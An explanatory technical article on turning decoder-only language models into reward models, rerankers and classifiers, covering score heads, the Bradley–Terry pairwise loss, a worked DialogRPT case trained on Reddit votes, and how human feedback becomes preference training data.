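# Training decoder-only language models to rank and classify text

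## How a text generator can be made to score text

A decoder-only language model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Meta's Llama models, is a neural network that reads text from left to right and estimates what comes next. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of text. To generate text, it predicts the next piece, appends it and repeats the process. If developers make a small change at the output end and train the network further on human judgements (fine-tuning), it returns a number or a label for a text instead of continuing it.

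People use the modified models in four main ways. A reward model scores responses to a prompt by how much people would like them, and developers use the scores to select responses or train another model. A reranker takes a search query and a document together and scores the document's relevance. A verifier estimates whether a solution to a problem is correct. A safety classifier predicts whether a text belongs to a category such as hate or self-harm.

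### What the network computes

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, each vector has 1,280 numbers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues turned this version into one of the first reward models for text.

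A stack of transformer blocks (36 in this GPT-2) then updates the vectors. In each block, an operation called attention brings information from other positions into each position. It computes a matching score between the position and every position available to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in a weighted average of the information at those positions. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

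In a decoder-only model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the mask that enforces this, which sets the matching scores of all later tokens to minus infinity so that their weights are exactly zero. Pretraining requires the mask because a model that had access to the next token could copy it instead of learning to predict it.

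After the last block, every position has a final vector, h. For each token in the vocabulary, the output layer multiplies h by that token's vector, number by number, and adds up the products. This sum, called a dot product, is the token's raw score, or logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues give the whole computation in three lines in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper that introduced GPT-1. GPT-1's output layer reuses the table of token vectors from the input, so a token becomes likely when its input vector has a large dot product with h.

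### Why the last token

Only the vector at the last position can reflect the whole text, because each vector depends only on the tokens up to that position. In the sentence "Great advice, if you want to get fired," the vector at "advice" is the same as it would be if the text ended there. A score computed from that vector would be based only on "Great advice," which reads as praise.

In encoder models such as BERT, every position attends to every other, so a classifier can use the output at any position, and by convention it uses the first token. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) follows the usual practice of applying the same classification head to the first token of an encoder and the last real token of a decoder, skipping the filler that pads short texts to a common length. In *Fine-Tuning LLaMA for Multi-Stage Text Retrieval*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023)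 build a reranker called RankLLaMA from Llama 2. Because each position in Llama attends only to itself and earlier positions, they append an end-of-sequence token after the query and document and compute the score from the output at that token.

The end marker can also improve accuracy. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic found that preference scorers trained with the marker were visibly more accurate than those trained without it. They hypothesize that it helps because a word or two at the end can reverse a statement, as in the example above, and because without a marker the network has to produce a sensible score at every point where the text might be over.

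In principle, that one vector holds all the information in the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard decoder-only model, with randomly initialised weights and ordinary gradient-descent training, two different texts lead to different last-token vectors with probability one. They also ran billions of comparisons on six existing models and found no two texts that shared a vector. But these results don't show that the information is easy to extract from the vector, which matters for scoring text.

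*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) raises the more practical concern that pretraining shapes the last vector for predicting the next token and does not train it to summarise the preceding text. The paper cites a comparison on 32 tasks that use a model's vectors to represent whole texts, in which vectors from intermediate layers often outperformed those from the final layer. The concern is greatest when a developer freezes the pretrained network and trains only the part that reads its output. Fine-tuning that also adjusts the layers underneath can move the relevant information to where that part reads it.

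### The score head

The part that reads the vector can be very small. A score head computes

r = w·h + b

where w is a list of numbers as long as h, the dot means "multiply number by number and add up", and b is a single constant. This is the output layer's own operation with one vector in place of 50,257. One can think of r as the logit of an extra token meaning "good" that the vocabulary happens to lack.

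For the GPT-2 model above, the head has 1,281 adjustable numbers, compared with about 64 million in the output layer. Ziegler and colleagues start w at random and take everything else from the pretrained model. The head therefore starts with no information about language and can only pick out a direction, so the network below has to arrange the vectors so that better texts lie further along it. Radford and colleagues had already measured how much the pretrained layers contribute to a classifier by carrying over different numbers of them. They found that each layer helped, by up to 9% in total on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

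The score head usually replaces the output layer, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and in *WorldPM* by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), which uses models of up to 72 billion parameters. The head can also sit beside the output layer. Askell and colleagues keep both, and train the model to imitate the better text in each pair while it learns to score. In a third arrangement, Cobbe and colleagues (2021), quoted in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), check answers to school mathematics problems with a head of just two new numbers, a gain and a bias that rescale the existing logits. This head makes a prediction after every token of the solution. Some designs have no head and take the judgment from the probabilities of words such as "yes" and "no", or from text the model writes.

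### Ranking and classifying

A ranker and a classifier can share everything up to the vector h. A classifier's head has one row of numbers for each label, and softmax turns its outputs into probabilities. *Dual-Tuned Experts* (2026) describes the standard version for Llama 3 as a linear layer on the last real token, trained with cross-entropy. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. When several labels can apply to one text, designers use separate yes/no outputs. The OpenAI moderation model in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has eight. Some of its categories are nested, so a hateful threat counts both as hateful content and as the more severe kind.

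A classifier's output is supposed to be meaningful for a single text, so a probability of 0.97 for "violence" should describe that text regardless of what else is in the queue. A ranker's scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. If all five answers it ranks are bad, one of them still comes first. That is fine for a search engine, which has to put something at the top, but a moderation team deciding whether to block a post needs a classifier, or at least a cut-off set using labelled examples.

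Ranking and classification overlap, since anyone can sort texts by a classifier's probability. Askell and colleagues instead turned yes/no questions into pairs, training the model to score a text followed by the right label above the same text followed by the wrong one. They acknowledge that this is not the natural loss for such data, but they wanted a single architecture for both kinds of task. This let them compare each scorer with a model trained only to imitate good examples, which ranked texts by the probability it assigned them. The scorer was clearly better at graded judgements, such as which of two summaries is better, but the two performed about equally on yes/no questions, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The yes/no result may be partly due to the baseline, since the code models had already been trained on a lot of Python, and Askell and colleagues note that experiments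 on mathematics problems had gone differently.

### From comparisons to scores

People find it hard to score text consistently. Ziegler and colleagues report that in early trials their labellers struggled to make fine distinctions when asked for an absolute score, so they asked the labellers to choose the best response instead. The model must therefore learn to produce scores from data that consist of choices.

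The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and assumes that a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Lambert's derivation writes each strength as p = exp(r), so that r can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) then gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

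The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the weights that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the negative logarithm of that probability for each pair:

loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

Suppose a model scores reply A at 2.0 and reply B at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted odds that a person prefers A are roughly 4.5 to 1. If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.20. If the labeller chose B, it is 1.70. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 either way. When the pair is in the right order, the loss shrinks towards zero as the gap widens (at a gap of 5 it is below 0.01). When the pair is in the wrong order, the loss grows by nearly as much as the gap does. Chess ratings use the same kind of formula, and Askell and colleagues use this loss to fit Elo scores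 for chat models, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons.

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability and loss as 2.0 and 0.5. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the constant b in the score head cancels out. Doubling both scores, however, doubles the difference and raises the probability from 82% to 95%.

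This training does not guarantee that a response scoring 3.0 on a cooking question is as good as one scoring 3.0 on a legal question. The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a model could add 10 to the score of every response to one prompt, and nothing to the scores for another, without changing the loss. To keep the overall scale steady from one training run to the next, Ziegler and colleagues shift and rescale their scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

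The network processes the prompt with each response separately, using the same weights, and only the loss combines the two scores. A model trained on pairs can therefore score a single response afterwards, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) notes.

Giving each response a single score assumes a lot. It rules out circular preferences, in which people like A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, and it treats all disagreement as noise around one true order. Disagreement is common in practice. When Ziegler and his co-authors each picked the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may also reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and the Bradley–Terry formula will fit that habit as readily as any other preference. Lambert calls Bradley–Terry a useful approximation,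 which seems right.

### How the method spread

GPT-1 had 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers. For each task, Radford and colleagues added one linear layer and a few marker tokens, then fine-tuned the model. It beat the best previous systems on 9 of 12 language tasks, but did worse than an older system on one small dataset of sentence pairs (56.0% against 61.7%). For multiple-choice questions, they ran the model once per candidate answer and compared the outputs, which amounts to ranking the answers. This scored 86.5% on a test of choosing the right ending to a short story, where the previous best was 77.6%.

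Lambert traces the modern form of learning a reward from human comparisons to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games from people's choices between clips of play. Ziegler and colleagues applied this approach to language models. Their labellers picked the best of four continuations, and the loss was a softmax over the four scores, which reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss when there are two. With 5,000 such choices they trained a reward model for writing style and used it to tune GPT-2. People preferred the tuned model's text to the original's 86% of the time. In summarisation, however, models tuned with 60,000 choices mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and the researchers suspected that labellers were rewarding copying because copied text was quick to check for accuracy.

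In 2020 a Microsoft team applied the idea to conversation with DialogRPT, a set of GPT-2 rankers trained on Reddit feedback. Anthropic's preference scorers and the mathematics checkers followed in 2021, InstructGPT and OpenAI's moderation model in 2022, and RankLLaMA in 2023. Base models have become much larger since GPT-2, but the method of reading a score from them has barely changed. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes the standard recipe as a decoder-only transformer trained with a pairwise Bradley–Terry loss on the final token's output, with the outputs at all other tokens unused.

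## A worked case: training GPT-2 to rank Reddit replies

DialogRPT is Microsoft's set of rankers trained on Reddit data. It is easy to follow from raw data to result because Microsoft published the paper, the code and the trained models. The figures date from 2020 and the model is tiny by today's standards, but developers still use the same steps.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, wanted to make chatbots less dull. Chatbots of the time could usually produce a relevant reply, but it was often something like "Me too!", which gives the other person little to respond to. One remedy is to generate several candidate replies and use a ranker to pick the best one. The team considered hand-labelling too slow and expensive at the scale they needed, and doubted that a single annotator could judge how engaging a reply is.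 They wanted something closer to a large collective vote, and Reddit already had years of user votes on replies.

### Three measures of feedback

Reddit is a discussion site that consists of thousands of communities, known as subreddits. Users comment on posts and on each other's comments, so a discussion forms a tree, and they can vote each comment up or down. Gao and colleagues take the path from the original post down to some comment as the context, and treat every comment directly beneath it as a reply to that context. They record three things about each reply:

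- Width, the number of direct replies it received
- Depth, the length of the longest chain of comments below it
- Updown, its upvotes minus its downvotes

Suppose a reply gets 17 upvotes and 3 downvotes, three people answer it, and somebody answers one of those three. Its Updown is 14, its Width is 3 and its Depth is 2.

Width and Depth have a rank correlation of 0.86, as one would expect of two ways of counting replies. Updown correlates with them at only 0.35 and 0.33. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who like a comment often feel an upvote is enough and don't reply. Because the measures capture different kinds of popularity, the team trained a separate model for each.

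### Why raw counts mislead

Training a model to predict a comment's vote count is problematic because the count depends heavily on things other than the text. A dull comment in a huge thread can collect more votes than a good one in a quiet subreddit, and comments that arrive early in a thread get more votes and replies than later ones. The counts also have a very long tail, with a small fraction of threads getting most of the feedback, so a few enormous counts would have a large influence on a model trained on the raw numbers.

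Votes also influence later votes. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, measured this by adding single votes at random to live Reddit content and recording the final scores four days later. In their sample of about 96,000 comments, one random downvote lowered the final score by 37.4% on average, not counting the vote itself. One random upvote raised the average score of posts by 11%, but not that of comments. These averages are rough because a few huge scores heavily affect them, but a single vote clearly can matter. One reason is that Reddit orders comments by score and by default displays only the top 200, so most readers of a popular thread never see the rest.

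Position alone can have a large effect on a post's score. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, compared articles on Hacker News, a technology site with a similar voting system, that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. Their starting position depended mostly on what else was in the ranking at that moment. Those that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third. Stoddard also cites a study of images on Reddit in which more than half of the popular submissions were reposts. The same image could get no votes the first time and thousands when reposted.

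### From threads to pairs

Gao and colleagues dealt with this by training the model on pairs of replies, to give the higher score to the one with more feedback, instead of training it to predict a count. Both replies in a pair answer the same context, so the popularity of the thread and the subreddit affects both. The replies were posted within an hour of each other, which limits the advantage of arriving first. The better reply must also lead by a minimum margin, so that the label does not depend on one or two votes. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes can only be the worse one in a pair.

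The published code, Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT*, sets the margin at 20 votes for Updown and at 4 for Width and Depth. It also requires a gap of at least 0.5 in relative rank, so the two replies must be at least half the ranking apart among all replies to that context. These margins may not apply to training pairs. The paper presents them as a general rule for constructing pairs, but Microsoft Research's notes to the code restrict them to validation and testing. If the notes are right, the model learned from many pairs with nearly equal votes, and the accuracies below were measured on easier pairs than the typical training pair.

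The rules don't remove every distortion. In a busy thread, an hour is long enough for a comment from the first five minutes to climb to the top before the other comment in the pair is posted. The rules also don't control for the two commenters' reputations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that social influence and unequal visibility may persist even within a pair.

They took their training pairs from Reddit discussions from 2011 and 2012. About two-thirds of the 133 million pairs are human feedback data: 40.7 million for Updown, 25.1 million for Depth and 22.3 million for Width. The other 46 million, explained below, pair a human reply with a fake one, though the paper's abstract describes all 133 million as human feedback data. For testing, they set aside 5,000 pairs per task from 2013 and made sure that no Reddit post appeared in both the training and test data.

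### The model and its training

The base model was the medium-sized version of *DialoGPT*, a GPT-2-style chatbot model that Microsoft had trained to produce replies, using 147 million conversational exchanges from Reddit. It had no instruction tuning. The training data runs from 2005 to 2017, which includes the test year, so it may have contained some of the test replies, but it did not include votes.

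Gao and colleagues added a score head at the last token and trained it together with all the layers beneath it, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The paper reports 354.8 million parameters and 12 layers, but these figures are inconsistent. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, each layer has about 12.6 million parameters. Including the token and position vectors, 24 layers give a total of 354.8 million, while 12 would give only about 204 million. A later model that starts from Microsoft's released Updown ranker also lists 24 layers in its configuration file, so the "12" looks like a mistake.

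Each training step used 256 pairs, with a learning rate of 0.00003. The code keeps only the last 50 tokens of each input, which preserves the end of the reply but can cut out the comment it answers if the reply is long. On a machine with Nvidia V100 chips, training ran at about 330,000 pairs an hour and took around 70 hours per model. Each model therefore trained on about 23 million pairs, which is roughly one pass through the Width data or a little over half a pass through the Updown data. The team stopped training when the loss on a fixed set of 1,024 validation pairs stopped improving.

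### One pair, worked through

The researchers scored five replies to the comment "I love NLP!" (natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language). "Me too!" got the lowest score on all three measures. A reply that invited discussion of how NLP works had the highest Depth score, since nobody can settle that in a turn or two. A question with many possible short answers had the highest Width score. A reply with a link to a free textbook had the highest Updown score, probably because readers upvote to say thanks. Its score fell only slightly when the researchers deleted the marker for the web address, so the model was not merely rewarding links.

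The published scores are sigmoids of the head's raw output, r. "Me too!" has an Updown score of 0.171 and the textbook reply 0.612. To find out what training would do with this pair, one first has to undo the sigmoid:

r("Me too!") = log(0.171 / 0.829) ≈ −1.58

r(textbook) = log(0.612 / 0.388) ≈ 0.46

The gap is 2.03, and sigmoid(2.03) is about 0.88, so the model gives the textbook reply an 88% chance of having more votes. If that reply did get more votes, the loss is −log(0.88), or about 0.12, and the weights barely change. If "Me too!" got more votes, the loss is about 2.16 and the weights change much more. The version Microsoft Research released gives slightly different scores, 0.111 and 0.613, which imply a chance of about 93%.

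The 0.612 on its own is not a 61% probability, because the zero point of the raw scores is arbitrary. Adding 1 to both raw scores would change 0.171 and 0.612 to 0.36 and 0.81 without increasing the loss.

### How well it predicted votes

Before DialogRPT, a common way to rank candidate replies was by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a reply of n tokens it is

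perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p(token))

where p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token after the context and the preceding part of the reply. A low perplexity means that the reply was easy to predict. Gao and colleagues computed it with DialoGPT. They also tried reverse perplexity, which measures how well a second model can predict the context from the reply and so favours replies that are specific to what came before. This table gives the pairwise accuracy of both methods and of DialogRPT on the 2013 test pairs, where guessing would score 0.500.

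| Method | Updown | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.488 | 0.508 | 0.513 |
| Reverse perplexity | 0.560 | 0.557 | 0.571 |
| DialogRPT | 0.683 | 0.695 | 0.752 |

Perplexity barely predicts feedback. With 5,000 pairs, random guessing would usually score within about 1.4 points of 50%, and all three of perplexity's results are inside or close to that range. This is because the most predictable replies are often ones that nobody upvotes. In the Reddit data, words associated with little feedback included "lol", "awesome", "wow" and "nice".

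Two much simpler methods did better than perplexity on Updown. Ranking each reply by the average feedback for replies of its length scored 0.531. A bag-of-words method, which averages the typical feedback for each word in the reply and ignores word order, scored 0.571, also beating reverse perplexity. Its advantage over the perplexity methods was that it used the votes. DialogRPT used them too, so its 11-point lead over the bag of words is the better measure of what a transformer adds.

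At an accuracy of 0.683, the model still ranks nearly one pair in three wrongly, even though the better reply had won by at least 20 votes. Much of this error may be unavoidable for any model that is given only the text. *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people hardly beat chance when guessing which post would be more popular. Those studies used posts rather than replies, so the comparison is loose.

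The model trained on Width predicted Depth reasonably well, and vice versa, but the model trained on Updown predicted both poorly. Training on upvotes is therefore a poor choice for a developer who wants replies that keep a conversation going.

### Why it needed a second classifier

People wrote every reply in the vote data, nearly always in answer to the comment above. The vote models therefore had no training on garbled or irrelevant replies, the kinds of bad reply a chatbot typically gives. In an example from Microsoft Research, DialoGPT answers the question "Can we restart 2020?" and the Updown model ranks the answers. "Yes, we can." scores only 0.302, while "I think I'll just sit here and wait for 2020" scores 0.429, near the top. The higher-scoring answer sounds like a popular Reddit joke but doesn't quite make sense.

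Gao and colleagues therefore trained two more models to recognise human-like replies. The first model's fake replies were real comments taken at random from elsewhere on Reddit (40.7 million pairs), so it had to learn whether a reply fits its context. The second model's fake replies were generated by DialoGPT (5.3 million pairs). Because DialoGPT's replies could sometimes pass as human, the team used only highly rated human replies as the good examples for this model. It distinguished human replies from generated ones about 98% of the time on Reddit, but the generated replies all came from DialoGPT, so it may have learned patterns specific to that generator.

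The model trained on random replies also worked to some extent outside Reddit. In a test of picking out real replies from a set of distractors, it was right 88.6% of the time on Reddit, compared with 56.0% for perplexity and 77.5% for reverse perplexity. Without further training, it was right 54.8% of the time on Twitter and 47.9% on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters. It beat perplexity by a wide margin on both, but it beat reverse perplexity by only three percentage points on PersonaChat.

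The final score combines everything:

score = P(human-like) × (w₁ × Width score + w₂ × Depth score + w₃ × Updown score)

Because the terms are multiplied, a reply that no person would write gets a low total however popular it sounds. To set the weights, the team had five people judge each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, choosing the reply they would rather send or receive. The feedback scores are not true probabilities, so the formula is more a practical recipe than a derivation, but including the human-like term raised agreement with annotators from 0.629 to 0.792. People comparing chatbot replies seem to care first about whether the reply makes sense.

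### What an upvote measures

Votes are distorted, but they do contain information about quality. Stoddard used voting records over time to estimate how many votes each article would have received if equal numbers of people had seen it, and found that actual popularity followed this estimate more closely than expected. This suggests that the ranking is not mostly luck. But "quality" here means appeal to the site's voters, and the result doesn't show whether their judgments are correct.

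In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) analysed 11 million Reddit posts from 100 subreddits to estimate what voters reward, adjusting for timing, community and the poster's record. Posts that opened a broad discussion had about 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help, and each standard deviation increase in readability raised the odds by about 40%. Toxic language lowered the odds by about 5%, and being a newcomer, which has nothing to do with the text, lowered them by about 6%. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the writing and the votes, and they concern posts rather than replies, but they are consistent with votes reflecting both good writing and what suits the community.

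A vote is still not a judgement of truth or relevance. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) warn against treating prominence on Reddit as a measure of relevance or consensus, since a comment may be prominent partly because early readers happened to reward it. Their audit of Reddit's own AI search tool found that it strongly favoured comments that were already visible. A ranker trained on votes can give such comments the same advantage.

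Upvotes also come from a crowd of onlookers, while a chatbot has to satisfy the one person it is talking to. Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker (2023), in *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation*, tested the DialogRPT models on Athena, a bot that talks to users of Amazon's Alexa. Annotators had approved the Updown model's top choice in only 29% of 89 test turns, roughly what random choice would achieve, since the annotated turns had 3.4 candidates on average. The Width and Depth models reached 46% and 47%, a set of hand-written rules for staying on topic reached 56%, and a ranker trained on Athena's own annotated conversations reached 71%. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the number of people who respond to a Reddit comment may reflect their opinions more than the comment's quality. The test was small, and the annotators were the researchers and their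 lab-mates, but the gap between 29% and 71% is too large to put down to chance.

Other builders of Alexa bots tended to prefer the human-like models. Saha, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Proto*, used these without DialogRPT's vote models. Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, tested all five models on real chatbot candidates. The one trained on random replies did best, with an appropriate top choice 48.1% of the time. That figure rose to 64.7% after they fine-tuned the model on about 1,500 conversations in which annotators had marked each candidate as appropriate or not. A BERT model trained on the same annotations, but without Reddit feedback, reached 65.9%.

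## Turning human feedback into training data

Feedback that is easy to collect, such as Reddit votes, tends to measure something slightly different from what the developer wants, and feedback that measures the right thing is scarce. Much of data preparation involves using both kinds as effectively as possible.

### Kinds of feedback

In a paid comparison, an annotator reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The developer writes the instructions and so decides what "better" means. This method is slow. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that their team of fewer than 20 annotators spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair and finished 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, at 10 to 70 cents per pair.

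A rating scores one response on a scale, often for several qualities. HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, has separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer can turn ratings into pairs and choose which quality to rank the responses by. Ratings can also record that both responses are bad, which a comparison can't. But people find it hard to use an absolute scale consistently, as Ziegler and colleagues found.

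Users of a product also give feedback on single responses, through likes and clicks. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) points out that this feedback comes from ordinary use, whereas a comparison requires showing people several responses and asking them to choose. A missing like is only weak evidence of a bad response, since most people don't bother to rate responses.

For search, annotators mark which documents are relevant to a query, but they can check only a few. A random unmarked document is usually unrelated to the query, so a reranker learns little from rejecting it. Developers therefore prefer hard negatives, which are documents that a faster initial search ranked highly but nobody marked as relevant. Ma and colleagues trained RankLLaMA this way. Some hard negatives are relevant documents that no annotator saw, so the method also adds wrong labels.

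The same idea works for chatbot responses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a set of 82,000 preference pairs, some from human-annotated data and some generated. In the generated pairs, the good response comes from the weaker of two language models, and the bad one comes from the stronger model answering an off-topic rewrite of the prompt. The bad response is fluent but answers the wrong question, so a ranker can't succeed just by picking the better-written response.

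Code can be labelled by running it. *CodeScaler* (2026) treats a solution as a good example if it passes every test and as a bad one otherwise. Faulty programs can pass weak tests and be wrongly labelled as good, so *CodeScaler* started with 24,000 problems whose tests had already been verified. It also used solutions to other problems as bad examples, much as DialogRPT used random replies.

Finally, a language model can do the labelling, which is cheap enough for millions of pairs but less accurate than using people. When Liu and colleagues had language models relabel pairs that people had carefully verified, the models matched the verified label on 75% of objective questions and 63% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people working without AI tools.

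### From a ranking to pairs

An annotator who ranks K responses to one prompt produces K(K−1)/2 pairs. Each response pairs with K−1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, and the annotator reads much less than if they compared each pair separately.

Pairs taken from the same ranking are not independent. If the annotator misjudges one response out of four, up to three of the six pairs may be wrong. The InstructGPT team had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time. Their reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the pairs together, so they kept the pairs from each prompt in the same batch. When using UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per question, Wang and colleagues took only two pairs from each set of four, so that no response appeared twice.

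### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B in every pair, and the test set records one annotator's choice for each pair. A model that always predicts the majority choice will score 75%. Two annotators chosen at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), so the model would match an annotator's choice more often than another annotator would.

Real datasets mix easy and hard pairs. If annotators agree with the majority 95% of the time on half the pairs and 55% of the time on the other half, the ceiling is again 75%, and a model that reaches it can't improve on either half. Developers can raise the ceiling by collecting more labels for each test pair. If three independent annotators each agree with the wider majority 75% of the time, their majority vote matches it about 84% of the time.

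Errors in the training labels do less damage, because random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some training labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a public set of pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% with half of them random, and 53.2%, close to chance, with all of them random. Accuracy on safety questions fell less than the average.

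That is an easy test, though, because real annotators' mistakes tend to be biased in the same direction. If they consistently favour long answers, collecting more of their labels will only strengthen the model's preference for long answers.

### Preference pretraining

One way to combine cheap and expensive feedback is to use them in sequence. Askell and colleagues introduced preference pretraining, which adds a stage to the usual process:

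1. Pretrain a language model on ordinary text (400 billion tokens in their case).
2. Train it as a ranker on millions of public pairs.
3. Fine-tune it on the small set of comparisons that matter, typically thousands to tens of thousands of pairs.

For the second stage they built 8.3 million pairs. About 70% came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, with an extra point if the asker had accepted it. An answer with 3 upvotes gets 2 points. Answers with 25 and 30 upvotes both get 5, so they can form a pair only if the asker accepted one of them. The Reddit pairs were comment threads that differed only in the last comment. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that undid suspected vandalism, with the restored text as the better version.

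The researchers then changed the form of the pairs, a step they call binarisation. If A beat B, they replaced that one pair with two:

GOOD:A over BAD:A

BAD:B over GOOD:B

The model now has to give a higher score when the label in front suits the text. Each new pair has the same text on both sides, so the loss never compares A with B directly. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models that had trained on binarised data were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than models that had trained on the ordinary pairs, even though binarising seems to lose information. With 5,000 pairs the advantage was 2 points.

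Askell and colleagues suggest that a model trained on ordinary pairs learns a detailed ranking of texts by popularity, which it must then unlearn if the new task ranks texts differently. They tested the idea on 676 made-up symbols in a random order. Models first learned a scrambled version of the order and then the true one. The more scrambled the first version was, the more slowly they learned the true one, and past a certain point they did worse than a model with no first stage. A model that had first learned only which symbols were in the top half did about as well as one that had started from a moderately scrambled order. Binarisation therefore guards against a mismatch between the votes and the final task, but if the two match closely, ordinary pairs should be better.

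With 500 fine-tuning pairs, preference pretraining clearly helped models above about 1 billion parameters and did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, but less. These results are averages over seven tasks, including comparing summaries, choosing a sensible ending to a description and judging ethical scenarios.

The stage worked only when the model was also trained to imitate the better text in each pair. With the ranking loss alone, the model improved slightly on very small datasets but fell behind models trained without the stage on larger ones. Training on imitation alone made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the ranking loss alone encourages shortcuts, such as judging by length.

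They also tried replacing the worse Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a language model. This helped more on the endings task and somewhat more on summaries, with mixed results on ethics. Models wrote the wrong endings and many of the summaries, so the ranker may simply have become better at spotting machine-written text.

### Which forum to learn from

Wang and colleagues repeated the idea with newer models and compared three forums as sources of data. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 800,000 pairs from each forum. They apparently used the version without instruction tuning, since they name the Instruct version where they use it. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, on RMB, and on choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. RMB's labels come mostly from GPT-4, with human checks.

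| Training data | RewardBench | RMB | Chatbot Arena users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4 | 76.7 | 62.8 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 62.9 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 59.5 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 66.1 | 60.2 |

Training on Stack Exchange data gives the best results on every test, while the order of the other two sources varies by test. Training on votes on mathematics answers alone works nearly as well as training on votes on everything. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences transfer between subjects. Another possible reason is that Stack Exchange voters reward correct, complete answers, and the benchmarks mostly do too.

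The size of the vote gap mattered less than one would expect from DialogRPT's 20-vote margin. Models trained on pairs only one or two votes apart scored 79.9 on RewardBench, compared with 84 to 86 for wider gaps, but they scored highest on another benchmark, RM-Bench. A strict margin therefore discards data for an uncertain gain, at least on this site.

The team then trained WorldPM on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They say they followed Askell and colleagues' binary approach, although the loss they describe compares the two answers directly. To test whether WorldPM was a good starting point, they fine-tuned it and the original Qwen model on three preference datasets. The results below are for the 72-billion-parameter version and are adjusted for length and formatting. The original model's accuracy is listed first and WorldPM's second.

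| Test | HelpSteer2 (7K pairs) | UltraFeedback (100K) | RLHFlow (800K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
| Chatbot Arena users | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Fluent but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
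| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

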